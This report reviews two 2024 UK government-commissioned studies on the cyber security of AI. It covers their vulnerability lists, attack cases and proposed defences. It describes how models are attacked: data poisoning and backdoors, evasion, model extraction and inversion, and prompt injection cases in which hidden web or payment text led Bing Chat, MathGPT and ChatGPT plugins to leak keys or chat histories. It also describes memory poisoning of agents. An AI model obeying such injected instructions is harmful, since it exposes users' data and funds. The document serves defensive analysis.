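# The Mindgard and Grant Thornton reports on the cyber security of AI for the UK government (2024)

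## Who wrote the reports, and what were they asked to find out?

The Mindgard and Grant Thornton reports are two studies of the cyber security of artificial intelligence. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned them and published them on 15 May 2024. DSIT took over the government's cyber security policy from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in February 2023, according to DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024).

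The accountancy and advisory firm Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University wrote the risk assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence*. Mindgard, a security company, wrote *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, a review of proposed defences.

### The two reports and their companions

Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University wrote *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence*, dated 26 March 2024, for DSIT. They were asked to identify the vulnerabilities at each stage of an AI system's life, how an attacker could exploit each one, and what harm would follow. They also had to separate weaknesses specific to AI from those of software in general. They worked mostly from the literature, with a cut-off of 10 February 2024, and reviewed government and industry reports separately from academic papers. They also interviewed two experts and five organisations,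 all of them Grant Thornton clients.

The Mindgard review, *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024), is the older of the two. Its only version is dated 9 February 2024, and its only author is Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's chief executive and a professor at Lancaster University. DSIT asked him what industry, government and academia had recommended for protecting AI, and how well those measures worked in practice. He drew 45 recommendations from 67 publications, nearly all of which appeared between January 2020 and 12 January 2024.

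Mindgard began in 2022 as a spin-out of Lancaster University and is now based in London. It sells automated security testing of AI, according to Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd*. The company therefore has a stake in the subject, since security testing is one of the 45 recommendations and Garraghan expects organisations to buy more AI security products. Grant Thornton sells advice to the kind of client it interviewed. These interests are a reason to judge the findings by their evidence rather than by their publication on a government website, though they don't make the findings wrong.

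The two reports are easy to confuse because both follow the AI lifecycle, cover attacks as well as weaknesses, and count 23 incidents and demonstrations. *With a startup's assist, the UK Government publishes new AI security guidelines* (Joseph, 2024), an article in the trade publication IT Security Guru, credited Mindgard with "identifying and mapping vulnerabilities across the AI lifecycle", which is almost word for word the task DSIT gave to Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University.

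Two further studies belong to the same set. For DSIT's *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast mapped what academics, companies, standards bodies and governments had published on the subject up to December 2023. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), the research firm IFF Research telephoned 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, to find out what they used it for and how they protected it.

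All this research was meant to support DSIT's consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and included a draft voluntary Code of Practice. DSIT organised its evidence-gathering around three questions: what the risks are, what others have recommended, and what businesses are doing. The risk assessment addresses the first question, the Mindgard review and the Belfast study address the second, and the survey addresses the third. The Belfast team surveyed a whole research field, including attacks, while Garraghan looked for measures an organisation could take.

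### Risks to AI, not risks from AI

DSIT limited the work to cyber security risks *to* AI. It left out AI safety in general and cyber security risks that stem from AI, on the grounds that other parts of government were dealing with them.

The reports cover attacks on AI systems, such as a criminal tricking a bank's customer chatbot into revealing somebody else's balance. They don't cover attacks that use AI against people, such as the same criminal using a different chatbot to write convincing phishing emails. They also exclude failures that involve no attack, such as the bank's chatbot giving a customer bad advice about a mortgage.

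Martinez del Rincon and colleagues used the strictest definition of a risk to AI. They counted a risk only if a deliberate attacker threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and they excluded bias, reliability and the use of AI to defend networks. The risk assessment is looser. It includes coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which may suggest insecure code to programmers. That is at least partly a risk from AI to other software, so it is an odd entry in a list of risks to AI.

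More fundamentally, security is also hard to separate from safety because DSIT itself treats cyber security as a precondition of safety. If an attacker has tampered with the bank's chatbot, its bad mortgage advice becomes a security matter. The distinction depends on whether there is an adversary, and the customer may have no way of knowing.

The scope otherwise covers every AI technology and every sector, including "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. Garraghan's coverage is narrower, dealing primarily with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A chatbot that follows hand-written rules could count as AI under the risk assessment's glossary, which includes "knowledge-based systems", but much of the Mindgard review would not apply to it.

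### The lifecycle of a bank's chatbot

Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University divide the AI lifecycle into design, development, deployment and maintenance. The bank's chatbot can illustrate what happens in each.

During design, the bank decides what the chatbot is for, such as answering questions about cards, accounts and loans. It gathers material for the system to learn from, perhaps old conversations between customers and staff. It also chooses a type of model and builds a prototype to see whether the idea works. Development comes next. The bank's staff clean the data, train the model on it, then repeatedly measure how good the answers are and make adjustments.

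During deployment, the bank makes the chatbot available to customers. It connects the chatbot to its app and, if the chatbot needs to answer questions about particular accounts, to customer records. Staff also check that it can handle the load. Maintenance continues for as long as the chatbot is in use. Products change and customers ask about new things, so the model becomes less accurate unless someone retrains it. Staff also fix bugs, install updates and watch for signs of trouble.

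Real projects are less orderly than this scheme. Retraining means the bank has to gather and clean data again, so Martinez del Rincon and colleagues describe the lifecycle as a loop that a project goes round many times. Many organisations also don't carry out the early phases themselves. In the IFF survey, buying external software was the most common way to acquire every type of AI. A bank that buys its chatbot depends on the supplier for most of the design and development, and takes on any mistakes the supplier made there.

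The reports also divide the AI lifecycle slightly differently. The risk assessment puts data gathering and labelling under design, so it lists the falsification of labels by an attacker there. Garraghan puts the preparation of training data under development, along with the corresponding defence of cleaning it. He also has "operation and maintenance" where the risk assessment has "maintenance". Matching vulnerabilities in one report with defences in the other, phase by phase, will therefore miss some pairs.

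### Five ways to attack it

In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker corrupts a model's training data, or the model itself, so that the model misbehaves later. If the bank retrains its chatbot on recent conversations, fraudsters could flood it with chats that give a false telephone number for the bank's helpline, hoping that the retrained model will pass the number on. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University list a cruder case from March 2016, involving Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people it talked to. Users of the message board 4chan organised to send it abuse, Tay produced abuse in return, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. A *backdoor* is a stealthier kind of poisoning, in which the model works normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker has planted.

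**Evasion** means altering a model's input so that it gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. If the bank had a second model screening messages for scams before they reached the chatbot, a fraudster might get a message past it by adding the right harmless-looking words. In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber evaded the antivirus product CylancePROTECT, which used AI to recognise malicious files. They assembled a string of characters that they could append to a malicious file to get it past the detector. In defining evasion, Garraghan stresses changes too slight for a human eye to notice, such as adjusting a few pixels of a photograph, but the Cylance case suggests that the changes need not be subtle if no human inspects the input.

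**Prompt injection** works on language models in particular because they receive both their instructions and the material they are to work on as text. An attacker can therefore put his own instructions in the material. For example, he might send a customer one penny with a payment reference that reads as an order to the chatbot, and wait for the customer to ask for a summary of recent transactions. Kai Greshake of Saarland University and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. With the user's permission, Bing Chat could read the web pages open in the browser. Text hidden in one such page made it try to coax personal details out of the user, who only had to chat with it and did not have to ask about the page. The risk assessment lists this vulnerability under "inadequate input validation and sanitisation", a phrase from ordinary software security.

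**Model extraction**, or model stealing, is the copying of a model's function. The attacker asks the bank's chatbot many questions and trains another model on the answers until it responds in much the same way. The bank loses what it spent on building the original, and it becomes less secure because the attacker can test attacks on the copy in private. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did both in 2020. They queried Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran Translate, built a copy whose translations were close in quality, and used it to design inputs that made the real services drop sentences or produce obscenities. They used model extraction to prepare an evasion attack, which is one reason not to treat the five dangers as separate problems with separate solutions.

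**Model inversion** targets the training data rather than the model. The attacker uses the chatbot's outputs to reconstruct data it was trained on, such as a customer's address in one of those old conversations. Garraghan's example is facial recognition, where a successful attacker recovers the faces of people whose photographs trained the system. None of the cases listed in the risk assessment is an inversion attack, but the one bank that Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University interviewed had included inversion in its own register of AI risks.

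### Did the reports answer an attack on the Ministry of Defence?

Joseph also claimed in the same article that the research and a draft code of practice were a response to "the Chinese cyberattack on the Ministry of Defence earlier this year", but the dates rule this out.

News of the attack broke on 6 May 2024, according to Chatham House's *MOD data breach shows supply chain security continues to be a top priority* (2024). The next day the Defence Secretary told Parliament that the ministry had found signs of the intrusion "in recent days" (Shapps, *Defence Secretary Oral Statement to provide a Defence Personnel Update*, 2024). By then the Mindgard review was almost three months old and the risk assessment six weeks old. IFF Research had started telephoning businesses on 10 January. Only publication came later, nine days after the news of the attack. The government announced the work at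 its CyberUK conference, according to the UK government's *Research on the cyber security of AI* (2024).

Computing's *MoD hack* relayed a report in The Guardian that Shared Services Connected Ltd, the contractor whose system the hackers entered, had known of the breach since February but kept this from the government until shortly before the news came out. If so, the government could not have commissioned the research in response to the breach before then, because it didn't know about it. Garraghan had in any case stopped collecting sources on 12 January.

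The subject does not fit either. The hackers got into a payroll system holding names and bank details, and Shapps did not mention AI or China. He spoke of a "malign actor" and would not rule out state involvement. BBC News' *MoD data breach* reported that ministers suspected China, and that China called the suggestion a slander.

DSIT instead traces the work to the National Cyber Strategy and to the guidelines for secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with foreign partners in November 2023. Joseph also seems to have confused two documents. The code on cyber governance, which she names and describes as aimed at directors and business leaders, is a separate one for all organisations that use digital technology. The draft Code of Practice in the Call for Views is for those who build AI systems, run them or control their data.

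## Which vulnerabilities and attacks does the risk assessment list?

Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University list 32 vulnerabilities by phase of the AI lifecycle, then 22 attacks and demonstrations of attacks. They drew the vulnerabilities from publications on AI security. The attacks almost certainly come from a single public catalogue.

### Where the list came from

Both literature reviews followed PRISMA, a standard for systematic reviews best known from medicine. The two review teams searched for terms such as "AI", "Risk" and "Cyber", discarded sources that failed their tests of scope, detail and rigour, and combined the relevant material from the rest. They used only English-language sources but set no earliest date, and they checked each other's searches and selections. By the February 2024 cut-off they had found 72 risk evaluations and 28 publications connected with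 government bodies or industry organisations.

Of these 100 publications, the authors counted 22 that discussed data collection and preparation and 19 that discussed model development, but only 7 that discussed distribution and maintenance. The list of vulnerabilities is similarly uneven, with 12 entries under design (where the authors put data gathering) and 4 under maintenance. Maintenance probably has fewer entries because researchers had written less about it, so the list doesn't show that an AI system is safest once it is running. The authors' breakdown of the publications by subject adds up to 110, so they presumably counted some twice.

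The risk assessment acknowledges that its keyword searches may have missed relevant work. It also found few real cases to study, and used interviews partly to make up for the shortage.

### Thirty-two entries and three tags

The risk assessment tags each vulnerability "AI", "Software" or "AI/Software". An "AI" vulnerability "emerges only due to the existence of AI". A "Software" vulnerability comes from the underlying software and would persist without AI. An "AI/Software" vulnerability can arise with either.

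| Phase | AI | Software | AI/Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (12) | Inadequate threat modelling; insufficient data privacy safeguards; inadequate security assessment in model selection; bias injection | Insecure authentication and authorisation; inadequate input validation; inadequate output encoding; insecure data storage and transmission; insufficient error handling and logging | Lack of robust security architecture; data collection and preparation; unreliable sources for data labels |
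| Development (8) | Insecure AI code recommendations; inadequate input validation; susceptibility to input perturbation | None | Code vulnerabilities; unsecured data handling; weak access controls; insecure AI supply chain; inadequate asset protection |
| Deployment (8) | Model stealing; model output accessibility | Lack of encryption during data transmission | Insecure API endpoints; infrastructure; cloud configuration; prompt extraction; inadequate evaluation and testing |
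| Maintenance (4) | Model decay and concept drift; insider threats | None | Delayed security patches; insufficient logging |
| Total (32) | 11 | 6 | 15 |

Some of the five attacks on the bank's chatbot are easier to find in the risk assessment than others. Evasion exploits "susceptibility to input perturbation", and model extraction appears as model stealing. Poisoning has no entry of its own, but it appears under bias injection and data labels, and in the notes on how an attacker would exploit poor security architecture, threat modelling or privacy safeguards. The entry closest to model inversion is "model output accessibility", which includes the theft of sensitive data by querying a model.

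The list also mixes different kinds of entry. Model stealing is an attack rather than a weakness, and an insider is a type of attacker. "Infrastructure" and "data collection and preparation" are ordinary parts of any AI project, and become vulnerabilities only if somebody handles them badly.

The tagging rule works well on two entries that share the name "inadequate input validation and sanitisation". The entry under design describes SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a badly built site runs them. On the bank's website, he might enter a command instead of a postcode in a branch finder. This could happen to a bank that uses no AI, so the entry is tagged "Software". The entry under development describes prompt injection, which is tagged "AI" because it needs a model to follow the injected instructions.

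Other tags are doubtful. The authors tag insider threats "AI", but dishonest employees stole data and sabotaged systems long before companies used AI. They also tag inadequate threat modelling "AI", though working out in advance who might attack a system is routine for ordinary software. By their own rule, both tags should be "AI/Software". Conversely, they tag prompt extraction "AI/Software", but this attack gets a language model to reveal its developer's instructions, so it can't happen without a model. Poor logging appears twice, tagged "Software" under design and "AI/Software" under maintenance.

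The rule is partly responsible. AI systems are made of software, so a weakness that persists regardless of AI will also arise when AI is present, and the second and third tags differ little. The count of 11 AI-specific vulnerabilities could easily be a few higher or lower. The broad proportion is more reliable. The risk assessment classifies 21 of the 32 as weaknesses that ordinary software can also have, so a company with competent security staff will already know most of the list.

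### Why the authors did not rank the vulnerabilities

The entries are not ranked by importance. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University say that any ranking would have been subjective and open to bias, and that they found no existing literature to base one on. For similar reasons, they assessed each vulnerability independently, without considering how one might lead to another or persist across several phases.

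Leaving out likelihoods is defensible. Ranking risks requires some idea of how often each kind of attack happens, and there were few real attacks to go on. A made-up score would have been worse than none. But without likelihoods, the result is more a catalogue of vulnerabilities than a risk assessment, and it doesn't help a company decide what to fix first.

The risk assessment could have covered impact more fully, as DSIT had asked for impact to be assessed. Its tables have columns for the vulnerability and its exploitation, but none for the harm that would follow. Harm appears within the exploitation column, often in very general terms. Nine of the 32 entries give "data breaches" as a consequence, without indicating whether one breach would be worse than another.

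Treating the entries as independent is a more serious problem, because attackers combine weaknesses. In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security used model extraction followed by evasion to get past ProofPoint's email protection system, which gave messages a numerical score to decide whether they were spam. They collected the scores that the system gave to various emails and trained their own model on this data, which gave them a rough copy of ProofPoint's. By studying the copy, they learned what earned a good score and wrote malicious emails that the live system let through.

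This single attack appears on the list as three entries in two phases: model output accessibility and model stealing under deployment, and susceptibility to input perturbation under development. A company that considered them one at a time might decide that visible scores were harmless and that a spam filter was not worth stealing. Garraghan does note that attackers in some of his cases used several vulnerabilities in succession. He also found that over 40% of published attacks used publicly available information about a model or public access to it.

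### Twenty-two attacks, mostly by researchers

Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University count 23 case studies in their summary, but their table has 22. These match the first 22 in MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but are listed in reverse order. The table begins with a leak of chat histories through ChatGPT plugins, which is number 21 in ATLAS according to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue. It ends with number 0, Palo Alto Networks' test of its own malware detector. MITRE's early *Case Studies Page* included 11 of the 22.

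The table does not credit ATLAS. It cites another publication for each case, and not all of these sources are plausible. For example, the source cited for a fraud against the identity-checking company ID.me dates from 2020, but the description of the case ends with a prison sentence in May 2023.

Garraghan lists 23 cases in an appendix, and 18 of them are also in the risk assessment. The risk assessment also has four cases that he leaves out: two tests by Palo Alto Networks, one by MITRE on a face identification service, and the replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 model by researchers at Brown University. The five cases he adds include an extraction attack on ChatGPT by a team he belonged to. Because the two reports mostly describe the same events, they are not independent evidence of how common attacks on AI were.

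The risk assessment presents its cases as "real-life examples" of attacks on working systems, but in most of them researchers were testing a system or demonstrating a weakness. In his appendix, Garraghan classes 14 of the 23 cases as proofs of concept, 2 as red teaming (attacks that an organisation stages to test its own defences) and 7 as production incidents. Those 7 are slightly over 30% of the total, although he puts the share at less than 30%.

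Only five of the seven cases involve a hostile outsider: the abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a flood of altered ransomware samples on the virus-sharing site VirusTotal, a malicious package aimed at users of the AI software PyTorch, and two frauds. In one of the other two, researchers at the security company spiderSilk discovered that the code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, was so badly configured that anyone could create an account. Neither report describes a malicious intruder. In the other, ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Garraghan labels this "indirect LLM prompt injection", but the BBC article he cites attributes the leak to a bug.

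The larger fraud took place in Shanghai, where two people deceived the facial recognition service of the local government's tax office. They bought high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market and turned them into video. They passed the identity check as the people in the photographs by using a virtual camera app, which feeds a program prepared footage instead of a live picture. They then used a shell company to send invoices through the tax system. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

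The other fraudster targeted California's unemployment benefits. Between October 2020 and December 2021 he submitted at least 180 false claims using stolen identities. ID.me checked claimants by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, so he obtained fake driving licences with pictures of himself in wigs and wore the matching wig for each selfie. He received at least $3.4 million. A court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

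Garraghan describes both organisations as victims of a "sophisticated and sustained" attack, which seems to overstate the case of a man wearing a wig. He also states that all but one of the cases used adversarial machine learning (techniques that exploit how a model learns or responds to its inputs), but his appendix does not support this.

- **PyTorch.** In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to a public code repository under the same name as a component that PyTorch needed. Installation software fetched the malicious one, which copied data from users' computers. The attacker did not have to manipulate a model at all.
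- **Clearview AI.** The weakness was an open door to the company's code, passwords and video samples. Garraghan labels this case "system intrusion", so it is probably his one exception.
- **ID.me.** The face comparison gave the right answer, because the selfie and the licence did show the same man. ID.me also used machine vision to check the licences, and accepted forged ones, so one can call the fraud evasion. But it required no knowledge of machine learning, only a convincing forgery.

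The ChatGPT bug also involved no adversarial machine learning. Neither did a demonstration in which a shared Google Colab notebook (an online document containing runnable code) gave an attacker access to the victim's files. That makes at least four such cases out of 23, and ID.me could arguably be counted too.

Garraghan again overstates the evidence when he claims that production incidents had involved every major type of attack on AI. His appendix includes model extraction only as proofs of concept and doesn't include model inversion. He is right that reports of prompt injection had been growing since 2022, but apart from the mislabelled ChatGPT bug, all six of his prompt injection cases are demonstrations by researchers. Neither report identifies a criminal who had used prompt injection by the start of 2024.

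### Attacks since 2025

ATLAS has since grown to 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and EC-Council, a cyber security training organisation, later counted 57. This growth does not measure how fast attacks are increasing. The security company Trend Micro, which contributed a case about attacks through cloud infrastructure, noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 cases in about five years. MITRE has since made contributing easier and begun monthly updates, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026).

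In the same September 2025 update, MITRE began to grade the evidence for each attack technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Neither 2024 report has a grading system as clear, though Garraghan's labels come close.

Some of the newer cases resemble earlier ones. Mitchell (2025) reported in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that testers at the biometrics company iProov used face-swap tools and a virtual camera to defeat a remote identity check in a test environment. The method was much the same as in the Shanghai case.

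The larger change concerns AI agents, which use tools such as email, web browsers and payment systems to act on a user's behalf. The techniques MITRE has added include planting false information in an agent's memory, altering its settings, and getting it to use its own tools to send out private data. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) picks out two ATLAS cases, both demonstrations by researchers. In one, AI workplace assistants misdirected payments. The other involved Morris II, a prompt that spreads by getting AI systems to copy it.

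*MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a talk by a member of MITRE's staff, covered recent malicious attacks on generative AI and on the computers that host AI systems, some of which needed no action by the user. A third-party overview with the same title lists cases added in early 2026, including malicious agents, compromised servers that supply agents with tools, and control panels left exposed to outsiders by users of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. In another case, SesameOp, attackers used OpenAI's Assistants API to send commands to malware. This case would fall outside the scope that DSIT set because the AI service was the attackers' tool rather than their target.

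Much of this fits the 2024 list. Hidden instructions in an email exploit inadequate input validation, as the term applies to AI. A malicious tool is a supply chain problem, and an exposed control panel comes under weak access controls or insecure API endpoints. These entries are broad, which makes them vague as advice but also lets them cover attacks that the list's writers had not seen.

Memory poisoning doesn't obviously fit any entry on the list. Suppose the bank lets its chatbot remember customers' details and make payments for them. A fraudster gets it to remember a false account number for a customer's landlord, and the next rent payment goes to the fraudster. The list's poisoning entries are about tampering with training data, but the fraudster changed the chatbot's behaviour through its memory.

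The list also has no specific entry for AI systems with excessive permissions. "Weak access controls" covers people's access to the models, data and development environment, not the AI's own access. An AI's permissions matter because a misled chatbot that can make payments could lose someone a month's rent.

The risk assessment's own table includes evidence of this problem. MathGPT, a public web application, used the language model GPT-3 to turn maths questions into computer code and then ran the code. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp injected instructions that made MathGPT reveal the key to its GPT-3 account. He could have used the key to exhaust the application's budget.

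The ChatGPT plugin leak came four months later. According to PromptRiskDB, instructions hidden on a web page made ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server, with the user's chat history in the image's address. When ChatGPT automatically requested the image, it sent the history to the attacker. The researcher also got one plugin to call another that the user had not asked for. A chatbot that could only reply in plain text could not have loaded the image or called the plugins.

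## Which defences did Mindgard find, and had they been tested?

One of the 45 recommendations Garraghan collected was to give a model few privileges and keep it away from critical services and data. That would have limited the damage in the MathGPT and ChatGPT plugin cases. But he found little evidence of how well any of the 45 worked against real attacks, and later research has shown that many defences fail when an attacker adapts to them.

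### How Garraghan chose his sources

Garraghan looked for any "technique, process, method, or strategy" that makes AI more secure. He searched Google Scholar and other databases for research papers, then followed up the works they cited. He found companies' security frameworks through Google and Bing, and on the websites of companies known to use AI on a large scale. He also searched government publications from countries including the UK, the US, Germany, Japan and Singapore. He used only English-language sources, all from 2020 or later except for a few influential papers, the earliest from 2014.

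There were already thousands of papers on the subject, so Garraghan had to be selective. He preferred one good example of each approach to several variations, and experiments to speculation. He also favoured papers that he judged, from his own expertise, to have a high impact. The two teams behind the risk assessment checked each other's selections, but Garraghan is the sole author of his review, and another expert might have chosen differently. This matters little for a list of the types of defence, but more for conclusions about how strong the evidence is.

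He left out documents from standards bodies because many were unfinished or behind paywalls. The Belfast study covered standards bodies, which partly makes up for the omission.

Garraghan's 67 sources are 30 academic papers, 18 government documents, 14 publications from technology companies, 4 from cross-sector groups and 1 news article. He attributes them to 56 organisations, but he seems to count each academic paper as a separate organisation. His own research group wrote at least two of the papers he cites to support recommendations, so 56 is probably too high.

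### Forty-five recommendations

Garraghan divides the recommendations into technical ones, which change the software, hardware, data or network access of an AI system, and general ones, which concern policy, governance and working practices. A technical recommendation could come from a documented case, a laboratory experiment or an expert's opinion that it might work, so it did not need a record of success.

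| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Design (3) | Model distillation; keeping models in the cloud rather than on local devices; using several models together |
| Development (13) | Sanitising training data; checking models for poisoning; input restoration; overfitting detection; rejecting harmful training examples; differential privacy; homomorphic encryption; watermarking; model hardening; code signing; varied sensors; AI security testing; vulnerability scanning |
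| Deployment (4) | Virtualisation; encrypting sensitive information; verifying models and related files; restricting software libraries |
| Operation and maintenance (7) | Reducing the detail in outputs; query limits; adversarial input detection; model obfuscation; content safety filters; jailbreak detection; copyright detection |
| General (18) | Legal compliance; stakeholder engagement; an organisational AI programme; limits on model behaviour; documented project requirements; threat identification; limits on public information; security trade-offs in choosing a model; limits on releasing model details; access control; monitoring; staff training; a company plan for AI threats; red teaming; following new threats; data security compliance; supply chain security; documentation of data, models, code and prompts |

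Some entries overlap. AI security testing and red teaming are nearly the same activity, and two entries advise against publishing technical details. One entry is wrong as written. Garraghan says that homomorphic encryption prevents a neural network from operating until someone decrypts the data, but it is designed to allow computation on data that stays encrypted.

The list also has little on prompt injection. Testing and vulnerability scanning apply to every type of attack, but the only technical entry where prompt injection is mentioned is content safety, which means filtering a language model's inputs and outputs.

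### Four defences and their costs

Training-data sanitisation defends against poisoning. Before the bank retrains its chatbot on recent conversations, staff set rules for what may go into the training data, perhaps excluding any telephone number that isn't the bank's own, and software removes the conversations that break them. The software also compares each day's conversations with the usual pattern and alerts staff to sudden changes, such as 500 mentions of the same unfamiliar number. Garraghan gives no cost, but staff have to investigate the alerts, and strict rules will discard some genuine conversations. Looser rules might let through a fraudster who adds a few false chats a day.

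Differential privacy protects the people in the training data. It limits how much an attacker can learn through model inversion or through *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular record was in the data. Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, one of which has a single conversation that the other lacks. A randomised training method M has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models:

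P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so one conversation can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. Developers typically achieve this, or a slightly looser version of it, by capping each conversation's influence on the model during training and then adding random noise. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate, especially on unusual questions.

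The protection is also weaker for information that recurs. If a customer's address appears in ten conversations, the multiplier for all ten together is e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7. Garraghan therefore goes too far when he says that differential privacy ensures outputs reveal no "additional information" about an individual record. He also lists it as a defence against model extraction, which is doubtful because differential privacy hides individual records and somebody copying the model wants its general behaviour.

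Query limits slow down model extraction, as well as inversion and evasion attacks that take many attempts. The bank makes customers log in and answers no more than, say, 200 questions a day from each. An attacker who needs 100,000 answers to train a copy would need 500 days with one account, but could finish in a day by using 500 accounts. Garraghan points out that the right limit is hard to set because some models take more queries to copy than others. A low limit inconveniences genuine customers, and no practical limit stops an attack that needs only one message.

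Adversarial input detection aims to catch evasion and extraction by checking each message before it reaches the chatbot. The software looks for resemblance to past attacks, behaviour unusual for that customer or a suspicious internet address, and blocks whatever looks hostile. Eleven of Garraghan's sources recommend this defence. Only model hardening, which means training a model to withstand altered inputs, has as many. He gives no cost for input detection either. According to *Beyond guardrails*, by the software company Red Hat, a small detector can miss an attack that the larger model behind it can interpret and follow, while a detector as powerful as the main model makes every prompt slower and more expensive.

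### Distillation, a defence with a known weakness

In model distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its answers, including its confidence in each one. For example, the teacher might give a customer's question an 80% chance of being about a card and a 20% chance of being about a loan. In theory, learning from these probabilities makes the student less sensitive to small changes in its input and so harder to evade.

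In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Garraghan cites the paper and acknowledges that distillation has "various weaknesses". Four of his sources, all from 2021 or later, still listed the technique. They include guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the non-profit security organisation OWASP. Distillation was also one of the remedies suggested after a 2021 demonstration of an attack on the security company Kaspersky's malware detector.

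Garraghan's task was to collect recommendations, so he had reason to include distillation. But he doesn't grade the entries by their evidence. Distillation and query limits each had four sources, so a company that looked only at the names of the defences and the number of sources would have thought them equally well supported.

### How many remedies had anyone tested?

Garraghan examined the remedies proposed for the attacks in his appendix. Only 7% of the attacks had a remedy that had been tested for effectiveness. Another 26% had remedies inferred from academic work on similar models, 27% had remedies with no supporting evidence, and 40% had no proposed remedy.

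These figures describe remedies for particular attacks, so they don't mean that 7% of the 45 recommendations had passed a test. Garraghan also doesn't say what total the percentages are based on. It can't simply be the 23 attacks, since 7% of 23 is 1.6, which isn't a whole number.

He names the two cases in which somebody reportedly examined a remedy in a system in real use. In the Kaspersky case, the remedy was to detect altered files by the traces that the alterations leave. In the case of the malicious PyTorch package, it was to make sure that users had the right software components, a sensible precaution that any software project would take. The Kaspersky case is therefore the only evidence from real use for a defence specific to AI.

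The appendix supports Garraghan's pessimism. It gives no remedy for 9 of the 23 attacks, including 6 of the 7 production incidents, the exception being PyTorch. Nearly all the proposed remedies are for researchers' demonstrations, and he marks most of them as suggestions that nobody is known to have carried out. He reasonably assumes that the organisations without a published remedy acted on the attacks but didn't disclose what they did.

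For most technical recommendations, the only evidence came from laboratories. An experiment can show that an attack is possible and that a defence stops it under certain conditions. It is much less useful for predicting how well the defence would work against a criminal who uses methods the experiment didn't test.

### Other gaps in the advice

Many of the recommendations come from the same few sources. Garraghan found that frameworks from organisations such as OWASP, MITRE, NIST and Google overlapped considerably and sometimes cited one another. In his own list, 20 of the 27 technical recommendations cite OWASP, MITRE or both, and 9 of the full 45 have only one source. A defence recommended in four frameworks may therefore reflect one opinion rather than four independent ones. He suggests innocent reasons for the overlap, including that the frameworks exist to collect good practice and that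 few organisations had published details of defences that worked.

The advice on model extraction was particularly weak. OWASP and MITRE referred readers to general controls, including at least 16 recommendations on governance and limiting data. Garraghan objects that some of these cannot work. Encrypting the bank's model may stop someone from stealing the file, but the chatbot still has to give customers readable answers, and an attacker can train a copy on those answers.

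He also found more advice on what to do than on how to do it, and little discussion of available tools. His own review has the same fault, as most entries are a few sentences long and the one on query limits does not suggest how a company might set a suitable limit.

Finally, many attacks rely on public information about models or public access to them. An attack developed on one model often works on another, so a criminal can practise on a free model before attacking a bank's. Garraghan could not find this problem described in the main frameworks, although they include advice that organisations publish less about their systems. He mentioned that advice but did not want secrecy to become the main defence.

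### Garraghan's commercial interest

Garraghan lists security testing, which his company Mindgard sells, as a defence against every type of attack. He says that model obfuscation, which disguises how a model runs on its hardware, can be "particularly effective" against some extraction attacks. He cites two papers for this, one of them by his own group.

His forecast of growing use of AI security products was right. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports that the number of UK providers of AI security rose from 66 to 111 between two successive studies, though this growth doesn't show that their products work. The main service was penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's system to find its weaknesses.

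Other parts of the review go against Garraghan's commercial interest, because a company selling specialist AI products would gain more from the view that AI needs its own kind of security. He considers many of the recommendations, particularly the general ones, to be conventional cyber security that organisations already practise. He also criticises much of the literature for treating AI security as separate from the security of other software.

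His finding about evidence suits him better, because a shortage of tested defences gives people a good reason to buy tests. But readers don't have to rely on his word alone, because they can count the missing remedies in his appendix.

### The evidence since 2024

Two later reviews for the UK government started from much larger bodies of literature. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* describes a review for DSIT that identified more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020. It came from Garraghan's university, but he is not one of its three named authors. They found five areas that needed more research:

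- ways to verify the integrity of data
- the infrastructure beneath generative AI and AI agents
- risks to and from users
- the origins of third-party models
- the disposal of AI systems

The first gap affects training-data sanitisation, because developers still have no reliable way to prove that their data is clean. Garraghan's list has no recommendation on disposal, the last gap. The Lancaster team identified where research was lacking but did not measure how often defences succeeded.

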